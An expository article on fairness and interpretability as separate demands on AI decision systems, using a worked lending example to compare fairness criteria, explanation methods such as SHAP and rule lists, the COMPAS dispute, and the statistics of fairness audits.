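# Fairness and interpretability as separate demands on AI systems, and the principles-based frameworks that combine them

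## What it means for an AI system to be fair and to be interpretable

Fairness and interpretability are separate demands that people make of AI systems, especially those that help decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or medical care. A fair system treats people and groups justly, both in its decisions and in how it reaches them. Interpretability, which many writers call explainability, is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Statements of AI principles commonly ask for both, and some researchers have tried to combine them in a single framework. Deepak P, Sanil V and Joemon Jose proposed two such frameworks in 2021.

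### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from people in group A and 500 from people in group D. Group membership is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not unjustly depend. In group A, 350 applicants have a high income and 150 have a low one, while in group D, 150 have a high income and 350 have a low one. In both groups, 90% of high-income applicants and 50% of low-income applicants would repay a loan. The lender approves all high-income applicants and refuses the rest.

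| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| High income (approved) | 350 | 150 |
| High income and would repay | 315 | 135 |
| Low income (refused) | 150 | 350 |
| Low income and would repay | 75 | 175 |
| All who would repay (base rate) | 390 (78%) | 310 (62%) |

Anyone can read this rule and apply it without a computer. Whether it is fair depends on what we measure. Let G be an applicant's group, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the lender approves.

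Demographic parity requires equal rates of approval:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = D)

The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group D, so its rule fails demographic parity, though how much that matters is debatable. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. One is that a decision-maker can satisfy it while treating a group badly. The lender could approve the 350 well-paid applicants in group A and the 350 badly paid applicants in group D, while rejecting everyone in group D with a high income. Both approval rates would be 70%, but half of the borrowers in group D would default. The other objection is that even perfect predictions can violate demographic parity. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 78% of group A and 62% of group D.

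Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which compares people who would in fact behave alike:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = D), for both y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1, this compares true positive rates, the share of good payers who get a loan. The lender approves 315 of the 390 good payers in group A (80.8%) and 135 of the 310 in group D (43.5%), so a good payer in group D is little more than half as likely to get a loan as one in group A. With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of future defaulters who get a loan, which are 35 of 110 in group A (31.8%) and 15 of 190 in group D (7.9%). The rule fails because both rates differ between the groups. It also fails equal opportunity, a weaker version that Hardt and colleagues also define, which compares only the true positive rates.

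Predictive parity turns the question round and looks at the people whom the lender approved:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = D)

Among approved applicants, 315 of 350 in group A and 135 of 150 in group D repay. The repayment rate is 90% in both groups, so the rule passes, and approval is equally good evidence of creditworthiness in each.

So one perfectly transparent rule satisfies predictive parity but fails demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. More generally, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

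None of these calculations required knowing the rule. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of decisions, outcomes and group labels, not on a model's features or inner form. An auditor could therefore test a lender whose model was secret. In practice, however, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the error rates cannot be calculated without that information. Hardt and colleagues also showed that two situations with different underlying dependencies can produce exactly the same statistics. No oblivious test can tell such situations apart, even in principle, though people might judge them quite differently.

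### Similar people and altered groups

The lender has kept the protected attribute out of the decision, which is the obvious remedy for discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the standard definitions of fairness as "fairness through unawareness". Its weakness is that other features carry the same information. In the example, 70% of the high-income applicants belong to group A, so income is a proxy for group. The case is hard because income is also a real predictor of repayment.

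Group rates say nothing about how the lender treats any particular pair of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the pair. Their principle, individual fairness, is that people who are similar in relevant respects should get similar decisions. Let d(x, z) measure how different applicants x and z are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which the lender approves or refuses x, and let D measure the distance between two such sets of probabilities. The requirement is that, for every pair,

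D(M(x), M(z)) ≤ d(x, z)

Whether the lender's rule satisfies individual fairness depends on d. If d is 0 between people with the same income level and 1 between people with different levels, the rule complies. If d is instead the difference in the chance of repaying, a high-income and a low-income applicant are only 0.4 apart (0.9 minus 0.5), but their chances of approval are 1 apart, because the lender approves every high-income applicant and refuses every low-income one. The rule then violates individual fairness, and the lender could fix it by approving low-income applicants by lottery, with a probability of at least 0.6.

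Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure of similarity to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They conceded that justifying access to such a measure was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They also noticed that a decision-maker can always meet the requirement to treat similar people alike by giving everyone the same odds. A 2021 conference poster, *What's fair about individual fairness*, raises the related objection that a decision-maker can meet this requirement while making people systematically worse off for no good reason, as a lender would by refusing all 1,000 applicants.

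Kusner and colleagues take a different route to the individual. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group. Write Ŷ(G←A) for the decision after setting the applicant's group to A. For an applicant in group D with observed features x, the condition is

P(Ŷ(G←D) = 1 | X = x, G = D) = P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = D)

Working this out requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from others and from unobserved background factors. One infers the applicant's likely background factors from the observed facts, changes the group in the equations, and then recalculates every variable that depends on it. The last step matters most because it changes whatever group membership causes. Changing only the group label on the application form would not affect the lender's decision, because the rule ignores the label.

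Whether the lender's rule is counterfactually fair therefore depends on the cause of the income gap, which cannot be determined from the table of applicants. If employers pay members of group D less for the same qualifications, some refused applicants would have had a high income, and therefore a loan, as members of group A, so the rule is counterfactually unfair. If the lender's advertising instead happened to reach richer members of group A and poorer members of group D, nobody's income would change with their group, so the rule is counterfactually fair.

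Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not cause. They also show that leaving the attribute out can do harm. In their example, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so they pay too much. In a linear model, adding race to the inputs corrects the overcharge, because the model can then separate a taste for red cars from aggressive driving.

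Researchers disagree about how far counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), one of the four people who first proposed counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that different causal models can fit the same data, so any predictor with equal approval rates is counterfactually unfair under some model that fits the data. The lender's case favours Silva. With selective advertising, the lender's rule is counterfactually fair even though its approval rates are 70% and 30%, so the equivalence can hold only under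 assumptions that exclude such cases.

### Ways of understanding a model

The lender's rule is interpretable in any sense of the word, but the word's meaning is much less clear for larger models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used it for several distinct ideas, often without defining it, and separated transparency (how the model works) from post-hoc explanation (what else one can learn from it). A model can be transparent in different senses. It is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning. A list of ten thousand sensible rules is decomposable but too long for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton therefore argued that rule lists, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact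 neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list.

An inherently interpretable model is one that people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising the share of cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The first rule uses sex, a protected attribute, and anyone who reads the list can see this and object.

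Scorecards are another kind of readable model. In one that Rudin reproduces, a person released at 22 with two prior arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and a total of two corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. Rudin contrasts such models with black boxes, which are either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by a company, so the lender's one-line rule would become a black box if the lender refused to publish it.

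Post-hoc explanations leave the model as it is and add a separate account of its output. Much of this work concerns feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a single output. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the case at hand. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when one knows only the features in the set S, and let n be the number of features. The credit for feature i is

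φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: reveal the features one at a time in random order, note how far the expected output moves when i appears, and average over all the orders. The credits add up to the gap between this output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scheme both has that property and meets two further conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when its contribution grows.

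An approved applicant in group D has two features, income and group. The lender approves half of all applicants, so the credits for the two features must add up to the rise from 0.5 to 1. Revealing income first raises the expected output to 1, and group then adds nothing. Revealing group first lowers the expected output to 0.3, the approval rate in group D, and income then adds 0.7. Averaged over the two orders, the credit is +0.6 for income and −0.1 for group, even though the lender's rule doesn't use group.

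Another common convention fills in a missing feature with random values from the whole pool of applicants, ignoring correlations between features. The group then gets an attribution of exactly zero, and income gets +0.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two conventions agree only when features are independent, and that neither result is an error, because each answers a different question. They trace much of the disagreement among attribution methods to choices like this one. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

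In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people the smallest change to the input that would have produced the result they wanted. This is meant to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A refused applicant, for example, would learn that a higher income would have brought approval. The method shares only a name with counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a decision is just by changing the applicant's group rather than things like income or debt.

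Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations in general because they cannot be completely faithful, meaning they cannot fully reflect what produced the output. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may rely on features the model never uses. The objection is strongest where an interpretable model would predict equally well, and Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

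Researchers also study large neural networks by examining their activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the input. These can represent recognisable concepts. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a method called TCAV, which trains a small classifier to recognise a concept in the activations and then measures how sensitive the prediction is to that concept. If the lender replaced its rule with a network that read applicants' letters, an investigator could check whether the activations reveal an applicant's group. To establish that the network uses this information, the investigator would also have to alter those activations and see whether the decision changes.

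Unlike older systems, language models can produce reasons in ordinary prose. Many generate a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer, and any of them will generate a justification afterwards if asked. A language model that refuses a loan might write that the applicant's income is too low. That sentence is easy to read, but it is more text from the same model and may not describe the computation behind the refusal.

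### Two research communities

Arguments about statistical tests of discrimination date to the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and then largely lapsed. They revived in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A team at the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Among defendants who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have received a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues independently showed that it was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

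Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found that both sides had their figures right. One side had cited the tool's unequal error rates, and the other its predictive parity. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Much of the fairness research that followed concerned these definitions of fairness and how to satisfy them.

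COMPAS also raised questions about interpretability, which a largely separate group of researchers took up. The tool draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. According to Rudin, the short rule list from Broward County predicts about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin also argued that ProPublica had mistaken an explanation of COMPAS for COMPAS itself. The reporters fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS, which may respond only to age and criminal history. This criticism applies to that inference but not to the difference in error rates, which ProPublica counted directly from outcomes.

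Interpretability research has its own history. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could report which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Models that learn from data lost this ability as they grew, and by 2016 interpretability had its own workshop at a major machine learning conference, where Lipton presented his critique of the term. SHAP and counterfactual explanations followed within a year or so, the latter with the EU's new data protection law in mind. Lipton observed at the time that demands for fairness often become demands for interpretable models, because accuracy scores give little assurance that a model does not discriminate.

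Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications from 2016 to 2025, describe "two largely independent research fields". They find that many explanation researchers assumed an explanation informs every group equally well, while many fairness researchers assumed bias lies in a model's predictions and not in the reasoning behind them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. A model may favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the effects cancel and approval rates are equal, while individual members still face different standards from everyone else.

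## How the two demands differ in purpose, stakeholders and kind of disagreement

*On Fairness and Interpretability* (Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose, 2021) draws six distinctions between the two demands before proposing ways to combine them. It is a short position paper that spends only a few sentences on each distinction, so its claims need checking against other research. The table lists the six distinctions and how well other research supports each one.

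| Point of difference | Fairness | Interpretability | Does the contrast hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: intellectual grounding | Political philosophy | Behavioural science | Yes, with some overlap |
| Purpose: tension with accuracy | A more complex model can be fairer as well as more accurate | A more complex model is harder to understand | Only for some definitions of fairness |
| Purpose: level of assessment | A whole process or set of decisions | A single decision | As a matter of degree |
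| Stakeholders: users' trust | Little gain in the short term | Quicker gain, so companies favour it | Little evidence |
| Stakeholders: field of application | Hiring, policing, benefits, healthcare | Robotics, human-computer interaction | Not as stated |
| Disagreement: kind of subjectivity | Political | Personal | In part |

### Purpose

Deepak P and colleagues see fairness as a matter of values, so they think technical work on it needs a better grounding in political philosophy. They place interpretability closer to behavioural science, because it depends on what users can understand, and much of the research appears at human-computer interaction venues. The lender can find out whether applicants understand a refusal letter by asking them, but asking them would not settle whether approval rates of 70% and 30% are just.

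Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) draw this contrast more sharply in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*. They reviewed more than 100 publications to find out what people hope to get from explanations of AI systems, and they split each want in two. For example, people want a system to be fair, and they also want to be able to tell whether it is. Explanations can help people assess any property, including safety and privacy, but they often leave the property itself unchanged. If the lender publishes its rule, everyone can see that income decides who is approved, but the approval rate in group D is still 30% until somebody changes the rule.

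On this account, people want fairness for its own sake and interpretability mainly as a way of finding things out. But the two overlap. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme from psychology that divides people's sense of fairness into the outcome, the procedure, and what people are told about the decision, which is called informational fairness. A lender that refused people without giving reasons would lack informational fairness even if every refusal were correct, so explaining a decision can be part of treating someone fairly.

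Behavioural scientists can also survey what people consider fair, but the researchers who run such surveys tend to acknowledge that the results cannot settle what is fair. Fairness and interpretability therefore still differ in their grounding.

Both demands can conflict with accuracy, but Deepak P and colleagues hold that the conflicts run in different directions. They cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that making a simple model more complex can improve both its fairness and its accuracy while making it less interpretable. Suppose the lender also looked at rent payments and could use them to identify exactly the 250 low-income applicants who would repay. Approving them would raise the share of correct decisions from 70% to 95% and bring both groups' true positive rates to 100%, but the rule would be slightly harder to follow.

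This result depends on the definition of fairness. Approval rates under the new rule would be 85% and 65%, so achieving demographic parity would still reduce accuracy. Like fairness, interpretability does not always reduce accuracy, as Rudin's rule list showed. Langer and colleagues also point out that developers can make a model more accurate by using explanations to find faulty training data.

The last difference in purpose is the level at which people assess each demand. Deepak P and colleagues say that one can assess interpretability decision by decision, whereas fairness usually requires judging the process or how decisions fall across many people. An applicant can tell whether a refusal letter makes sense without knowing about anyone else, but would need data on many applicants to see a gap in approval rates between groups.

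Both sides have exceptions. A single pair of cases can prove a breach of individual fairness, if the two applicants are alike in every relevant respect and the lender approves only one. Proving that no breach exists is much harder, since 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. Interpretability can apply to a whole model. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses a common distinction between local explanations, which account for a particular output, and global ones, which describe a model's overall behaviour. Anyone who reads the lender's rule understands all 1,000 decisions. Even a local explanation may rest on facts about other people. For example, the SHAP credits for an approved applicant in group D depended on the approval rates for group D and for the whole pool.

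*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) adds that even a model that satisfies individual fairness gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, based on how similar people behaved in the past. The lender, for example, refuses all 500 low-income applicants, although half of them would repay. Binns contrasts this with an older legal ideal, individual justice, which requires somebody to consider each case on its own, including facts that application forms don't cover. By that standard, individual fairness is a kind of group fairness with very small groups, and the difference in level between fairness and interpretability is one of degree.

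### Stakeholders

Langer and colleagues sort the people with an interest in an AI system into five classes: developers, deployers, users, affected parties and regulators. One person can belong to several classes. The list is still in use, for instance in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*. Langer and colleagues also match each class with what it is most likely to want. They took some matches from the literature and supplied others themselves, mostly by common sense.

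Fairness gives the developer of the lender's model a target, such as bringing the two groups' true positive rates closer together. Interpretability helps the developer find faults. A developer who can see what the model relies on may notice, for example, that it reads some monthly incomes as annual ones.

The deployer is the lender's management, which decides to use the model. A fair model protects management against claims of discrimination. Explanations help management check that the model complies with the law and persuade staff to accept it, but they can also help applicants game it. Langer and colleagues give the example of a personnel test that becomes useless once candidates know how to game it. Likewise, loan applicants who learn that only income counts have a reason to overstate theirs.

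Loan officers, who are the users, have little direct stake in fairness, apart from not wanting to carry out unjust decisions, and Langer and colleagues do not list it among the things that users especially want. Interpretability affects officers' work every day. An officer who knows that the model uses last year's income can see that it is probably wrong about an applicant who has just started a much better job, and can also see when there is no reason to overrule it.

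The applicants are the affected parties. The 175 people in group D who would repay but cannot get a loan have the most to gain from a fairer rule. An explanation does not get them a loan, but it lets a refused applicant correct a wrong income figure or dispute the rule.

The regulator tries to secure fairness across the whole market, and interpretability helps it hold someone accountable when things go wrong. If the lender refuses a creditworthy person, the regulator needs to know whether the fault lies with the developer who chose the inputs, the manager who approved the model or the officer who typed in the wrong salary.

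Applicants also compete with one another over fairness, but not over explanations. If the lender has money for only 500 loans, equal approval rates would mean 250 loans for each group, and group A would get 100 fewer than it does now. Explaining a refusal to someone in group D takes nothing away from group A. A company can therefore offer explanations with less fear of angering customers.

Deepak P and colleagues expect the private sector, which develops most AI, to prioritize interpretability for a different reason. They argue that interpretable results win users' trust in ways that fair ones may not, at least in the short term. The evidence that interpretability wins trust is thin. Dozens of the publications that Langer and colleagues reviewed link explanations to trust without testing the link. Of the eleven that did test it, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six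 were inconclusive. Langer and colleagues also argue that trust should match how well a system works, so an explanation that exposes a fault ought to reduce trust.

Fairness can also affect trust, provided people know about it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,193 people in the United States read about an algorithm that helped with either hiring or bail decisions. Participants trusted the algorithm more when told that it treated all groups equally than when told that it favoured historically privileged groups. *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021) estimated how much different principles contributed to approval of an AI system among 1,099 people in Germany, and fairness had slightly more weight (0.66) than explainability (0.57).

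In both studies, however, the researchers supplied the information about fairness. A real applicant sees a refusal letter but not the lender's approval rates. Companies may well find that explanations bring more goodwill than fairness does, because customers can see them.

None of this shows what companies prioritize in practice. The closest evidence is about the people who work on AI. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked respondents to pick the five most important of twelve values. The 140 AI practitioners whose answers they analysed picked fairness more often than a representative sample of Americans did. This result goes against the prediction, but employees' values are a poor indicator of how their employers spend money.

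In the same survey, ratings of fairness and transparency moved together across applications. This casts doubt on the suggestion by Deepak P and colleagues that interpretability may matter most in areas such as robotics, where people interact closely with machines, and fairness in socially important decisions such as screening job applicants. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of several values for a bank's loan model, a clinic's diagnostic system, targeted advertising and film recommendations. Compared with the bank, fairness ratings were 0.10 lower for advertising and 0.18 lower for films, from a baseline of 0.81. Transparency ratings were 0.08 and 0.16 lower, from a baseline of 0.77. Neither differed significantly between the bank and the clinic.

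*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern across twenty uses of AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for the importance of interpretability was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In a further experiment, people rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were higher and, separately, when the system was allocating something scarcer, and both conditions apply to loans.

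*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives more detailed evidence from two British citizens' juries. The 36 jurors spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. For recruitment, 24 of them thought it very or fairly important that people receive an explanation, and 26 thought so for criminal justice. Deepak P and colleagues associate both fields with fairness. One of the jurors' reasons was that explanations help people find and remove bias, which would explain why the demands for fairness and interpretability rise together. US credit law also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan.

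The jurors did treat healthcare differently. Only 10 of the 36 thought an explanation important for diagnosing strokes and 13 for allocating kidneys, and in both cases more than 30 chose the most accurate system even though it offered no explanation. But they gave up explanation to gain accuracy, not fairness. Participants in the studies by Nussberger and colleagues also chose accuracy over explanation when they had to pick one, slightly more readily when the stakes were high. None of these studies tested robotics directly, so interpretability may matter a great deal there. It clearly matters in lending and hiring as well, so the proposed division between fields fails.

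### Political and personal disagreement

Deepak P and colleagues accept that both demands are subjective. They think disagreements about fairness often stem from political positions, while disagreements about interpretability are usually personal, in that one user finds an explanation clear and another doesn't, whatever their politics. They also say that supporters of individual fairness are likely to be politically to the right of supporters of group fairness, but they give no data for this.

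Political views influence judgements of fairness. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 Americans to rate how fair it would be for an algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant, such as age, race or previous offences, in bail decisions. Left-leaning respondents generally gave lower ratings for all eight facts, but ranked them in much the same order as right-leaning respondents. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to choose fairness as one of the most important values and 15.5% more likely to put it ahead of performance.

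But party differences do not always appear. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) surveyed people about how to distribute free transport to court in a place where Black residents lived further from the courthouse. Most were willing to see somewhat more people go to jail overall to give more rides to Black clients. The average preference was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and opinions varied widely within each party.

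None of these studies compares individual with group fairness. The experiments by Lima and colleagues come closest, because their equal-treatment algorithm gave similar people the same chance regardless of group, which is roughly what individual fairness requires. Opinions of this algorithm did not vary with political leaning. In hiring, liberals rated an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups about as highly as the equal-treatment one, while conservatives rated it about as badly as one that favoured privileged groups. For bail, political leaning made no significant difference to opinions of the algorithm favouring marginalised groups, but race did, with non-white participants more favourable than white ones. These experiments test the question only indirectly, because favouring a group differs from equalising rates between groups, but they give no sign that individual fairness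 appeals mainly to the right.

The categories also fit poorly on a left-right scale. Predictive parity is a group measure, but the lender's current rule satisfies it, and someone who doesn't want to redistribute loans could endorse it. ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on group measures in the COMPAS dispute.

Binns argues that individual and group measures can express the same moral views, and that the real dispute is over what causes the differences between groups. Suppose someone believes that wage discrimination explains the entire income gap among the lender's applicants. On this view, 70% of group D would have a high income without discrimination, as in group A, so discrimination has held back 200 of the 350 low-income applicants in group D. A similarity measure that matched those 200 with high-income applicants in group A would require the lender to approve them, which would make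 both approval rates 70%. Individual fairness would then produce demographic parity, though the lender would struggle to identify those 200 people. Someone who attributed the gap to people's own choices would compare applicants by their actual incomes and find nothing wrong with the present rule.

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that people do reason about causes. It asked 85 participants, most of whom knew something about machine learning, to rate systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Where separate models for each group had been equally accurate, participants preferred a combined system that was also equally accurate for both. Where one group's model had been ten points more accurate, they tended to prefer a system that kept the gap. But that preference was no longer statistically significant when the group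 with the more accurate model also had three or twenty times as much training data, an imbalance that suggested the gap came from data collection.

People's views of fairness also vary with their own outcomes and experience. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, cites two studies in which people tended to think an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people with direct experience of similar decisions judged the use of defendants' data differently from people without such experience.

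Personal differences are easier to see with interpretability. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) observes that even an accurate explanation may be incomprehensible to someone who knows little about AI. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) had people choose between counterfactual explanations and rankings of the factors behind a decision, and linked their preferences to their scores on a test of how readily people question their first intuition. A lender can cater for such differences by telling one applicant what income would have brought approval and giving another a list of factors. Deepak P and colleagues suggest using feedback from users to learn which kind of explanation suits each person.

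A lender can explain a decision differently to different people, but it cannot accommodate different views of fairness in the same way. One applicant may favour demographic parity and another predictive parity, but the lender makes only one set of 1,000 decisions, so the same approval rates apply to everyone. This part of the contrast holds even though the claim about left and right does not.

It is less certain that interpretability is politically neutral. In the regressions by Jakesch and colleagues, a more liberal outlook was associated with higher ratings for both fairness (0.056) and transparency (0.049). Only the fairness figure was statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that politics affects one and not the other. Tailoring explanations to users' tastes is also a problem, because a lender that tests several explanations and keeps the most popular may choose the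 one that makes a refusal easiest to accept, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

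## How fairness and interpretability are measured

Group fairness has many exact measures because it depends on things an auditor can count. For each group, the lender's record can be summarized as four counts: good payers approved, good payers refused, defaulters approved and defaulters refused. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all compare ratios of these counts. People disagree about which ratios should be equal, but anyone with the counts will calculate the same ratios.

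Interpretability depends on what a person understands, and such tables don't record that. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) noted that researchers had formalised fairness and privacy but still lacked a formal definition of explanation. They wrote that researchers mostly judged interpretability on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it".

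### What a fairness audit needs

To check any group criterion, an auditor needs the lender's decisions and each applicant's group label. Predictive parity also requires repayment records for approved applicants, which the lender will have in time. For equalized odds, the auditor must also know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender never learns. The lender may also lack group labels. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the methods it reviewed assume complete group labels, which organisations rarely have.

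The auditor must also choose a criterion. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, suggest starting from the harm each kind of error causes. When a hospital uses a model to decide which patients get extra support after discharge, missing a high-risk patient can lead to a preventable death, whereas a false alarm wastes a nurse's time. They would therefore compare groups on the rate of missed cases. Lending is less clear-cut because both errors harm the applicant, who is either wrongly refused a loan or wrongly approved and then defaults.

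Finally, the audit needs enough people in each group. Suppose that 10 of the lender's applicants are over 65 and the lender refuses 8 of them, compared with half of all applicants. A lender that refused each of the 10 with a probability of one half would still refuse 8 or more about 5.5% of the time. By convention, statisticians call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so 8 refusals fall just short of significant evidence of discrimination against older people. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, likewise calculate that an auditor would need to see at least 9. If the lender refused 90% of all applicants, a subgroup would need at least 35 members, all of them refused, before an auditor could show that it did worse than everyone else.

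For larger groups, an auditor can put a 95% confidence interval around the gap in approval rates. If the rates are a and d in groups of n_A and n_D people, the interval is

(a − d) ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n_A + d(1 − d)/n_D)

The lender's gap is 40 percentage points with 500 people in each group, so the interval runs from 34 to 46 points. With only 10 people in each group, the interval for the same gap would run from roughly zero to 80 points. The formula is unreliable for groups this small, and Ferrara and colleagues replace it with a Bayesian method.

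Many audits compare the gap between groups with a fixed threshold, which is the same for a group of 10 people as for a group of 10,000. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data 20 times, then trained and audited a model on each split. For one small subgroup, using a threshold of 10 percentage points led to a finding of unfairness in about half of the splits, while their own test gave the same result every time. Thresholds can also miss small but real gaps in large groups. Small subgroups are common because race, age and sex together divide the people in the COMPAS data into 36 categories.

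Error rates need even more data, since a true positive rate uses only the people who would repay and a false positive rate only those who would not. The lender's true positive rate for group D uses 310 people, and its false positive rate for group A uses 110. Real audits can have far less data. One comparison of true positive rates by race in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) used 43 hospital readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in the other. The study also reran its models under different numerical settings to check whether the audit results changed. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error already left in doubt, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

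An audit may find no significant gap only because a subgroup has too few people to detect one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a subgroup unresolved rather than fair, and reporting its size along with the smallest gap the data could have revealed. Where people suspect harm in a group too small to test, it recommends examining the decision procedure, including the features it uses and how the protected attribute could affect the result. Auditors can do this only if they understand the model, so interpretability can provide evidence about fairness when there is too little data for a statistical test.

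### Why fairness measures conflict

More data would not reconcile predictive parity with equalized odds, because the conflict between them is arithmetical. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV the repayment rate among those approved. In a group of N people, the lender approves TPR × p × N good payers and FPR × (1 − p) × N future defaulters. The ratio of defaulters to good payers among approved applicants is therefore

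(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

Rearranging gives the identity behind Chouldechova's proof:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For the lender's group A, (0.78/0.22) × (0.1/0.9) × 0.808 = 0.318, and for group D, (0.62/0.38) × (0.1/0.9) × 0.435 = 0.079. These results match the false positive rates of 31.8% and 7.9% in the original example.

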